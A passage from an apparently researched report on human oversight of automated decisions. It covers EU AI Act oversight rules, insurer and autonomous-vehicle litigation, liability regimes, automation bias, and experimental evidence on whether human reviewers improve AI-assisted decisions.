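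The Act also reduces the problem that Metikoš identified. He wrote about the Commission's original proposal, which gave affected people no right to an explanation. Article 86 of the final version gives them this right for significant decisions that a deployer bases on output from most listed high-risk systems. The right covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and it still applies when a human reviewer took part.

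### Two people for a face match

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. The rule also excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so a lender that compares an applicant's selfie with their passport does not need two reviewers.

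The protection depends on the word "separately". Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

or 1% of them. If the second reviewer copies the first, the figure stays at 10%. Two people who judge the same blurred image beside the same high similarity score will probably fall somewhere in between, even if neither sees the other's answer. The Act's introductory notes accept that the system's logs may be enough to record the two verifications. Such logs can show that two people clicked at different times, but not that they judged independently.

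### Which model fits the texts?

Chiodo and colleagues argue that current law concentrates on a person who comes in at the end of the process, and that regulators should prefer involved interaction. For example, if software asked the lender's reviewer whether a postcode was relevant, or what should replace a missing credit history, she could object before the score existed. They think such questions would have helped SCHUFA stay outside Article 22, since the questions had no yes-or-no answer that the bank could have approved without thought.

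That might have worked, but a bank could also write a rule for answering those questions, and Chiodo and colleagues concede that an algorithm might be able to answer them all. The Amsterdam court had already found two reviewers' decisions insufficiently documented. Ten logged answers would be better evidence than one logged click only if the log also showed that someone had thought about the answers.

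Their description fits Article 22 better than Article 14. Article 22 applies to a decision, so courts look for a person close to that decision. Article 14 covers the whole period in which the system is in use and includes detecting unexpected performance, which a reviewer cannot do from a single letter. It does not require the software to put questions to anyone. It expressly includes a stop button, which in Chiodo and colleagues' model gives a person no influence over the output. Involved interaction is one permissible way to meet Article 14, and perhaps a good one, but the Act does not require it.

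Baum and Laux's reading is closer to the text. They argue that the effective switch role Article 14 calls for may protect people better than the gate role Article 22 appears to demand. The powers Article 14 describes, which are to disregard an output, reverse it or halt the system, are all corrective. A lender could satisfy Article 14 without having its reviewer approve every letter, as long as she could detect problems and act on them.

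Article 14's double verification rule for face matches, however, is a gate, since nobody may act on a match until two people confirm it. The EU legislature evidently thought a switch was too weak for that use. Baum and Laux base their contrast on the wording of Article 22, which they take to depend only on whether a human was present in the decision. The guidelines and the Amsterdam court already require more than presence, so the two articles are closer in practice than their wording suggests.

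A switch role may also leave the lender at risk of breaching Article 22. Suppose its reviewer watches a dashboard, opens a few suspicious files and reverses some of those refusals. That could be effective oversight under the AI Act. But the software alone decided the 950 refusals she never opened, so the lender would need one of the Article 22 exceptions for them, along with a person to hear the applicants who contest them.

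In a 2025 critique cited by Chiodo and colleagues, Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that Article 14 deals adequately with automation bias, because it focuses on providers and pays too little attention to design and context. The vendor can warn the reviewer about the bias but cannot stop her manager from rating her on files per hour. Article 26 makes the lender partly responsible for that, through its duties on training, authority and support.

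### Is a doctor's signature a review?

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so patients who object when an insurer uses an algorithm to help refuse payment have to rely on other laws or the terms of their insurance. Two federal lawsuits from 2023 concern what a doctor did before an insurer refused to pay.

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in California, concerns software called PxDx, which compares a patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that the insurer considers appropriate for it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna doctors had signed off on refusals in batches, and had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months at an average of 1.2 seconds each. At that rate the work takes

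300,000 × 1.2 = 360,000 seconds

or 100 hours in total. The patients allege that nobody examined their claims individually, although their plans or state law required a doctor to do so. Cigna disputes this account and says that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims and allowed others to continue.

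*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a case in Minnesota, concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement and pressed employees to keep patients' stays close to the estimates. UnitedHealth answers that the tool is only a guide and that its medical directors make the coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so a court could compare that promise with what happened.

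Both rulings concerned whether the claims could go forward, and neither found that the doctors' review was a sham. If the allegation of pressure in the Minnesota case is true, the doctors' formal authority would matter little, because their employer would have fixed the answer in advance. The 1.2 seconds in the Cigna case would be far too short to read a medical record but possibly long enough to confirm that two billing codes do not match, so the dispute is also about which task the doctor was supposed to perform.

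The complaint against UnitedHealth also alleges an error rate above 90%, based on how often patients won their appeals. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If 20 of every 10,000 people refused care appealed and 18 of them won, the appeals would not show whether the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate could be much lower, though many wrongly refused patients may also have been too ill to appeal.

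Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred health insurers from letting an AI tool refuse care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another qualified health professional must make that decision after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own medical history and circumstances. An insurer there can no longer defend a refusal by showing only that the doctor who signed it had the authority not to sign.

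## Who is held liable when the arrangement fails?

California's rule settles who must make the decision, but not who must compensate a patient harmed by a wrong one. Courts and prosecutors have considered few cases in which a person was supervising an automated system. One of the best documented involves the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018.

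### The crash in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this sequence of events.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
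| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched back and forth between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, with no room left to steer around |
| 0.2 | It sounded its first alert and began to slow the car gently |
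| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of Herzberg's earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking across the road. Uber had also programmed it to wait one second after detecting an emergency before responding, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. It did not alert the operator during that second. Afterward, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely, and by then it couldn't. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. On a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking at the software's limit starting 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced that to about 17 mph.

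The operator's job was to watch the road, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and step in before the software noticed anything. The software's warning came only a fifth of a second before impact, but she had a clear view of Herzberg for the full 5.6 seconds. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

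The operator held a switch role, and Uber had made it harder to perform. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), the company had gone from two operators per car to one. It recorded operators on camera but rarely checked the recordings. It caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the eleven months to February 2018. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's videos. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received an award for her performance. The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

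Uber's software also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. So her death depended on the operator looking away and, very probably, on Uber's choice to leave the car without a working substitute for Volvo's emergency braking.

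The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes from watching a machine that usually works. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not assign fault or liability, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil actions for damages.

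### What happened to the operator and to Uber

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Chiodo and colleagues write that the law failed to hold the company accountable "in any way or form", and that both criminal and civil liability fell on the operator. They are wrong about civil liability, because Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death, on terms it did not disclose. Arizona's governor also had the state suspend Uber's testing there eight days after the crash. Settling did not amount to admitting fault, and the suspension came from the state rather than a court, so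 the complaint that no court held Uber responsible is still correct.

The case only partly fits Elish's moral crumple zone. The operator took all the criminal blame for a failure that her employer had helped to create. But Elish's term describes people with little control over the system, and this operator could probably have prevented the death by looking up. Chiodo and colleagues list fatigue among the failures, although the NTSB looked for evidence of it and found none.

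### A jury divides the fault

A driver's phone also played a part in *Benavides v. Tesla*, but in that case a jury decided how much of the fault was Tesla's. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) describes the April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was using Autopilot, the driver-assistance system in his Tesla Model S, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

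In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla's part of the compensation came to $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Those figures imply total losses of

(19.5 + 23.1) / 0.33 ≈ $129 million

Florida generally makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Courts do not reduce these damages to match the defendant's share of the fault. Although the jury considered the crash mostly the driver's fault, Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, nearly three-quarters of the total award.

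The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked a restriction on using Autopilot on roads like that one, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Florida courts have two tests for a defective design: whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), from business groups supporting Tesla, argues that the car passed both tests. It says that these features were not standard in 2019, that braking for obstacles beside the road would cause false alarms, and that McGee had overridden the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator.

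Their last point is serious because a driver who presses the accelerator has taken back part of the control. But the complaint about the camera concerned what happens before the driver does that. A manufacturer that relies on a person to watch the road can expect some people to stop watching, and the plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have designed for this. The NTSB had made a similar criticism of Uber, which had the camera but rarely used it.

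The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict or order a new trial, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want the punitive award limited to three times the compensation, or about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), so the division of fault may be overturned.

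### Why the reviewer seldom pays

Most claims against the people around an AI system rely on older, more general rules, such as negligence and an employer's vicarious liability for wrongs its staff commit at work. Under comparative fault, a court divides responsibility by percentage among those whose fault contributed to the harm, often including the injured person.

Suppose a wrongful decision at the lender causes a £9,000 loss, and a court puts 10% of the fault on the reviewer, 50% on the manager and 40% on the vendor. The lender pays for both of its employees:

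0.10 × £9,000 + 0.50 × £9,000 = £5,400

and the vendor owes £3,600. If the lender and the vendor are jointly and severally liable, the applicant can collect the whole £9,000 from the lender, which then has to recover £3,600 from the vendor. The reviewer will usually pay nothing, because claimants pursue the party with money or insurance.

An employed operator who makes a mistake is more likely to lose her job or, in the worst case, get a criminal record than to pay damages. Vicarious liability moves the duty to compensate from employee to employer, but a criminal conviction stays with the offender. In the Tempe case, the company paid the family and the operator was prosecuted. An account of liability therefore needs to cover both the civil claims, which show what the company paid, and the prosecution, which shows what a person risks by accepting a role like the operator's.

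A refused applicant may have no claim in negligence. English courts, for example, are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, such as the extra interest on a more expensive loan. He may do better under a contract, a discrimination statute or Article 82 of the GDPR, which allows claims for damage caused by a breach of the regulation. A GDPR claim would normally be against the lender, because it decides how his data is used.

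### Defective software in Europe

Product liability in the EU is strict, so a person harmed by a defective product can claim against its manufacturer without proving fault. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) notes that the EU revised its Product Liability Directive in October 2024 and extended it to software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new version into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

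The revision also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

Having a human in the loop protects the manufacturer less under these rules than it protected Tesla under Florida's. If a defect and a third party's carelessness together cause the harm, the manufacturer still owes the injured person the full amount, though it may be able to recover some of it from the third party. If the new directive had applied to the Key Largo crash and a court had found the car defective, the victims could have claimed all of their compensation from Tesla instead of 33%.

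None of this helps the lender's applicant, because the directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial loss. The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims over harm from AI easier to prove. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission abandoned the proposal in February 2025, so national law still determines what such a claimant has to prove.

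### Liability by role

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates roles in advance and attaches duties and legal protection to them, rather than leaving a court to divide the fault after a crash.

| Role | Who holds it | Main legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | The company, often the manufacturer, that puts a vehicle forward for authorisation | Answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives itself |
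| User-in-charge | A person in the vehicle who could take the controls while it drives itself | Cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, but must respond to a request to take over |
| No-user-in-charge operator | A licensed company that oversees journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is in charge | Must deal with problems during the journey, such as a breakdown |

The user-in-charge is still responsible for matters such as insurance and the condition of the car. If the car signals her to take over, her immunity ends after a transition period, whether or not she has responded. A company that gives the regulator false safety information, or withholds safety information, commits an offence, and senior managers can be liable too. Under a separate Act of 2018, the insurer compensates the victim of a crash that an automated vehicle caused while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money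 from whoever was at fault.

The immunity applies only to vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. To qualify, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Uber's test car could not have qualified, because its operator's job was to monitor it and intervene, and neither could a system like Autopilot, which requires the driver to keep watching the road. Under UK law, the person at the wheel in both crashes would have remained liable as the driver.

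The Act does not reassign the blame in cases like Tempe, but it does prevent a company from marketing a car as self-driving while depending on a person to catch its errors at a moment's notice. If the person has to watch, she is legally the driver. Otherwise, she is protected until the car has given her a proper chance to take over, and an alert 0.2 seconds before impact would not count.

The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027 and would bring forward a permit scheme for pilot taxi and bus services to spring 2026. No court has yet applied the new roles to a serious crash. Lending has no equivalent, and nobody has defined what a reviewer there would have to do to earn immunity.

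### When nobody can prove the cause

For involved interactions, where causes can be hard to separate, Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts borrow from the UK's asbestos cases. The claimants had mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, and had worked for several employers who exposed them to it. Doctors could not tell which employer's fibres had caused the disease, so no employer would have been liable under the ordinary rule, which required a claimant to prove that a particular employer had caused it.

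In *Fairchild* (2002) the House of Lords made an exception, holding that an employer who had wrongfully exposed the worker was liable if the exposure had materially increased the risk. In *Barker* (2006) the judges limited each employer's liability to its share of that risk. Within months, Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma in the Compensation Act 2006, so a victim can recover everything from any one of the employers, who can then claim contributions from the others. In a £200,000 claim where one employer accounts for 30% of the exposure and the other, now insolvent, for 70%, the family would recover £60,000 under *Barker* and £200,000 under the Act.

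Chiodo and colleagues propose that courts could similarly hold liable anyone who materially increased the risk of a human-AI failure, including a company that overworked its reviewers or trained its model on badly biased data. This would stop a company from escaping liability just because its contribution is hard to isolate. But the comparison is weak in several respects.

No amount of evidence could answer the question the asbestos claimants faced, but a lender with proper logs can often find the cause by rerunning the file. When evidence is missing because the lender kept no logs, a more direct remedy would be a rule that presumes causation against whoever failed to keep them.

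English courts have also confined the exception mainly to cases where every possible cause works in the same way, such as asbestos from several employers. In *Wilsher* (1988), a premature baby lost his sight after doctors gave him too much oxygen, but four other conditions could have caused the blindness. The House of Lords refused to infer that the oxygen was responsible. A human-AI failure looks more like *Wilsher*, because fatigue, poor training and biased data are different kinds of cause.

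Dividing the damages would be difficult too. Courts could compare employers by the length and intensity of exposure to asbestos, but there is no common unit for comparing a tired reviewer with a biased data set. The rule might also fail to protect the reviewer, whom Chiodo and colleagues want to protect. A reviewer who clicked through files carelessly has also increased the risk, so if a court applied the 2006 Act's version of the rule to her, she could owe the entire loss. In practice her employer would probably pay, but because of vicarious liability, which would have applied without the asbestos cases.

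### Sharing liability between the maker and the user

Liability also affects how people behave before anything goes wrong. Obidzinski and Oytana study this with a game between the maker of an AI system and a user who takes advice from it, where a bad decision harms a third party. The law first fixes the share of damages each must pay. The maker then chooses how accurate to make the AI and what to charge. The user decides whether to buy it, sees its prediction, and chooses how much effort to put into her own judgement.

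The AI and the human contribute different information. In one of the paper's examples, the AI predicts whether a patient has cancer, and the doctor judges whether he would benefit from intensive treatment if he does. At the lender, the software might predict whether an applicant can repay, while the reviewer judges whether the loan would help him. The lender makes the loan only if both assessments are favourable. When the software wrongly predicts that an applicant can repay, the reviewer can therefore sometimes still prevent harm by rejecting the loan as unhelpful.

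Let q be the software's accuracy, v the chance that a loan would be useful to an applicant who can repay, and c the damage from a loan that he can't repay. After a favourable prediction, the expected damage that a complete review prevents is

(1 − q) × (1 − v) × c

If q is 0.90, v is 0.5 and c is £9,000, the review is worth £450. Obidzinski and Oytana represent automation bias as an overestimate of q. A lender that thinks the software is 95% accurate values the same review at £225. If the law also makes the vendor pay half of any damages, that value falls to £112.50, and the lender has even less reason to pay for careful reviewing.

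Without the bias, the best rule in the model is to make the user fully liable. The user then has the right incentive to be careful and will pay more for accurate software, which gives the maker a reason to improve it. With the bias, the user is too careless, and the maker's incentive depends on how the user perceives improvements. If a lender using the software always imagines half as many errors as there are, an increase in accuracy from 90% to 92% looks like one from 95% to 96%. The lender will pay for only half of the real improvement, so the maker will invest too little.

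| When true accuracy rises, perceived accuracy rises | Accuracy if the user is fully liable | Effect on accuracy of moving some liability to the maker | Effect on the user's care |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | Too high for its cost | Falls towards the best level | Could go either way |
| Less | Too low | Could go either way | Falls, unless accuracy drops enough to offset this |

The bottom row is uncertain because more accurate software makes the user less careful. If the maker has to pay for some of the resulting mistakes, it may prefer not to improve the software. The top row has the paper's more surprising result, that moving liability away from the user can make her more careful. This happens only because the software gets worse and she checks it more, and only if that outweighs the effect of having less at stake. It would be odd to change the law for that reason.

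The model therefore supports the view that automation bias can justify making the maker pay part of the damages, but it doesn't by itself show that the maker should. Obidzinski and Oytana say that the right division depends on the size of the bias and how it changes with accuracy, both of which will vary between products. They assume that the maker has no competitors and that both sides can pay the damages, and they use no data on real users. They also consider a negligence rule that would make the maker liable if the product's accuracy fell below a minimum. They doubt that courts could set the right minimum, and a minimum could not correct an accuracy that is too high for its cost.

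The model's "user" both buys the software and makes the judgement, but at the lender different people do these things. The lender pays for the software and decides how many minutes a review gets, while the reviewer supplies the effort. Full user liability in the model corresponds to making the lender pay. If the reviewer had to pay personally, she would have a strong incentive to be careful but couldn't give herself more time, and she probably couldn't afford the damages.

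### How jurors judge doctors who overrule AI

A reviewer may also work differently because of how she expects others to judge her. Researchers have tested how people judge doctors by asking members of the public to act as jurors in invented malpractice cases.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave about 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a case in which a patient was harmed. An AI system recommended either standard or non-standard treatment, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting it. When the AI recommended non-standard treatment, they did not similarly favour a doctor who rejected it and provided standard treatment instead. Jurors seem to give some weight to following usual practice and some to following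 the AI's advice, so a doctor is safest providing standard treatment that the AI has recommended.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), about 1,300 participants read about a patient who was suing because a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. In some versions an AI had also missed it, and in others the AI had found it.

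| Missed condition | Sided with the patient if the AI also missed it | Sided with the patient if the AI found it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 64% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same error in both columns. The defence did not do significantly better when the AI had also missed the problem than when no AI was used, so the effect mainly disadvantaged the radiologist.

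Unlike the participants, who knew how each case had ended, a radiologist has to decide without knowing the outcome. If an AI flags 100 scans and 90 are false alarms, a radiologist who dismisses those 90 and one of the 10 real problems is right about 99 scans. But the jury will hear about the one she missed, with a record showing that the AI had flagged it. Evidence about how often the AI raises false alarms could put her decision in context, and the researchers found some evidence that giving participants the AI's error rates made them less likely to side with the patient.

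Participants in both experiments read short written cases and did not hear witnesses or deliberate with other jurors, so real verdicts may differ. Still, the lender's reviewer works with a similar record. If the software recommends a refusal and she approves a loan that the applicant then fails to repay, the log shows that she ignored a correct recommendation. If she confirms a wrongful refusal, the log shows that she and the software agreed. She therefore has a reason, separate from automation bias, to follow the software even when she thinks it is wrong.

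## Does a human reviewer make decisions better or fairer?

A reviewer who follows the software to protect herself adds little to its accuracy, but many reviewers use their own judgement. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on whether people decide better when they work with AI, and the answer depends on what the researchers compare the human-AI pair with.

Suppose the lender drops its deferral system, and the reviewer now sees the software's recommendation on every application and makes each decision herself. As before, the software alone would make 76 errors in 1,000 applications, and she alone would make 100. If she makes 88 errors with the software, the lender can truthfully report that AI improved her work, because she makes 12 fewer errors than she would alone. It can also truthfully report that removing her would prevent 12 errors, because the software alone would make only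 76.

Comparing the pair with the person alone is most useful where the law requires a person to decide, because the only open question is whether to give that person an AI. A lender deciding whether to keep its reviewer should compare the pair with the AI alone. Researchers also compare the pair with whichever of the two does better alone, to see whether combining them was worthwhile. At this lender, the software does better than the reviewer. If the software made 120 errors alone, the pair's 88 would be fewer than either made alone.

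### Averages from experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the pooled results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

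People working with AI did better than people working alone, with an effect size (g) of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people working with AI did worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

These averages combine two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54. One study that used the same set-up for different tasks found both patterns.

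| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI. Someone who does little better than chance on hotel reviews cannot reliably tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. This explanation fits the results, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

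Results also varied by task. The pairs showed a loss when choosing between fixed options (−0.27), as lending mostly requires. They seemed to gain when creating something, such as a text or an image (0.19), though that gain could be chance. In more than 95% of the arrangements, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the lender's reviewer now does. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, as a deferral system does. Their average effect was positive, but the margin of error ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so they don't show whether dividing the work is better.

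Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

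So generative AI has not changed the pattern. It is less clear that the shortfall has grown, because the margins of error overlap and leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the estimate from −0.35 to −0.20.

The 2026 analysis differed from the 2024 one in two details. People gained more from AI that explained its answers, whereas explanations had made no significant difference in 2024. Pairs that divided the work also did better than pairs that didn't, which is encouraging for deferral. However, the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat these findings as ideas for future experiments.

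The 2026 figures have some other weaknesses. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI, from a different company, agreed with 90% of the decisions at the first screening and 83% at the full reading, and found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers it checked. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so the AI in it is generally older than what a lender could buy today. If newer models beat people at more tasks, adding a person will lower accuracy in more organisations.

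Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the full analysis came from experiments that measured how the AI performed alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not that adding a person improves on the AI alone.

The "better of the two" baseline also puts the pairs at a slight disadvantage. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will still score higher by chance in any given experiment, and the analysis compares the pair with that one, even though a lender doesn't know in advance which it will be.

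### A judge and a risk score

Professionals often know things about a case that the software doesn't, but most experimental tasks leave out this extra knowledge. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. A scoring tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. In the trial, the judge received a PSA report only in randomly selected cases.

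| | Judge without the PSA report | Judge with the PSA report |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Judge's decision matched the PSA | 70% | 76% |

When given the report, the judge still went against it in about a quarter of cases, and was more lenient than it recommended in about 70% of those.

To find out whether the report made the decisions more accurate, the researchers had to deal with missing outcomes. When a judge sets cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment gets round this, and a lender could use the same method. Suppose it splits 2,000 applicants at random into two groups of 1,000. In one group the reviewer works alone and makes 600 loans, of which 80 go unpaid. In the other she sees the software's recommendations and also makes 600 loans, of which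 60 go unpaid. Let G be the number of people in each group who would repay a loan if they got one. The lender doesn't know G, but it should be about the same in both groups. Her errors are the unpaid loans plus the good applicants she refused:

without the software: 80 + (G − 520) = G − 440

with the software: 60 + (G − 540) = G − 480

She makes 40 fewer errors with the software, whatever G is. The lender therefore knows that the software helped, even though it still doesn't know how many errors she makes in total.

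Ben-Michael and colleagues did the equivalent calculation for the court and found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy with and without the report, for any of the three risks. The estimates were fairly precise, so the trial probably did not miss a large benefit.

No arrestee in the trial had their case decided by the PSA alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. Following it automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white arrestees. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts. In this court, the PSA didn't improve the judge's decisions, and replacing the judge with software would probably have made them worse.

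Whether the PSA's recommendations would have been worse than the judge's decisions depends on how bad one thinks unnecessary bail is. In the 2024 preprint of the same study, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the data clearly favour the judge only if one unnecessary bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then misses a court date. When the outcome is violent crime instead, the threshold is 0.35 times. Below these thresholds, the data favour neither the judge nor the PSA.

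The trial covers one county, and this analysis used only about 40% of its enrolled cases, but the result is not unusual. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on such tools, mostly from the United States, and concluded that they have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

One reason may be that the tools are only moderately good. A common measure is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend than to one who doesn't, where 50% is no better than guessing. Six pretrial tools scored between 64% and 73% in a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite. Judges also override the tools often, and few studies have tested whether the overrides help. A judge may notice remorse, which the tool has no record of, but may also be tired or put off by someone's manner. Similarly, the lender's reviewer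 has more information than the software when she meets an applicant, but she may not use it well.

### Advice that is wrong or unfair

Other professionals have followed bad advice more readily than the Wisconsin judge did. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians did worse when they saw a suspect prediction than when they worked without AI, although they had the same kind of patient records in both cases. Checking the prediction against the records would have been enough to avoid this, but many evidently didn't check or weren't persuaded by what they found.

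The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether they would correct discrimination by an AI. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair AI, their decisions showed less gender bias, although their own prejudices still had an effect. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

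This suggests that a lender would prevent more discrimination by testing the vendor's model for it before use than by telling the reviewer to look out for it, because a single refusal rarely looks discriminatory.

A reviewer can also make decisions more accurate and less fair at once. Say the software wrongly refuses 4% of applicants born in the country and 8% of those born abroad. The reviewer catches half of the mistakes in the first group but, because she shares some of the software's suspicion of foreign bank records, only a quarter of those in the second. That leaves

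4% × 0.50 = 2%

8% × 0.75 = 6%

Both groups are better off than before, but applicants born abroad used to be twice as likely as local applicants to be wrongly refused and are now three times as likely. A lender that counted only total errors would conclude that its reviewer was doing well.

An earlier paper on the Wisconsin trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative signs that the PSA report spared some women unnecessarily harsh decisions and made the judge stricter with men whom the tool rated as risky. The later analysis found no significant change in accuracy for either sex. A change in who is treated strictly can still matter for fairness even if the overall error rate stays the same.

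### The case against relying on reviewers

The best-known argument against relying on human reviewers is Ben Green's 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. He also found that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because having a person involved reassures the public and gives agencies and vendors someone else to blame.

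Green wants an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports the kind of oversight it proposes. The public or its representatives should then be able to review that case. An agency without this evidence should not get to use the algorithm just by adding a reviewer, but Green does not conclude that the algorithm should decide alone either.

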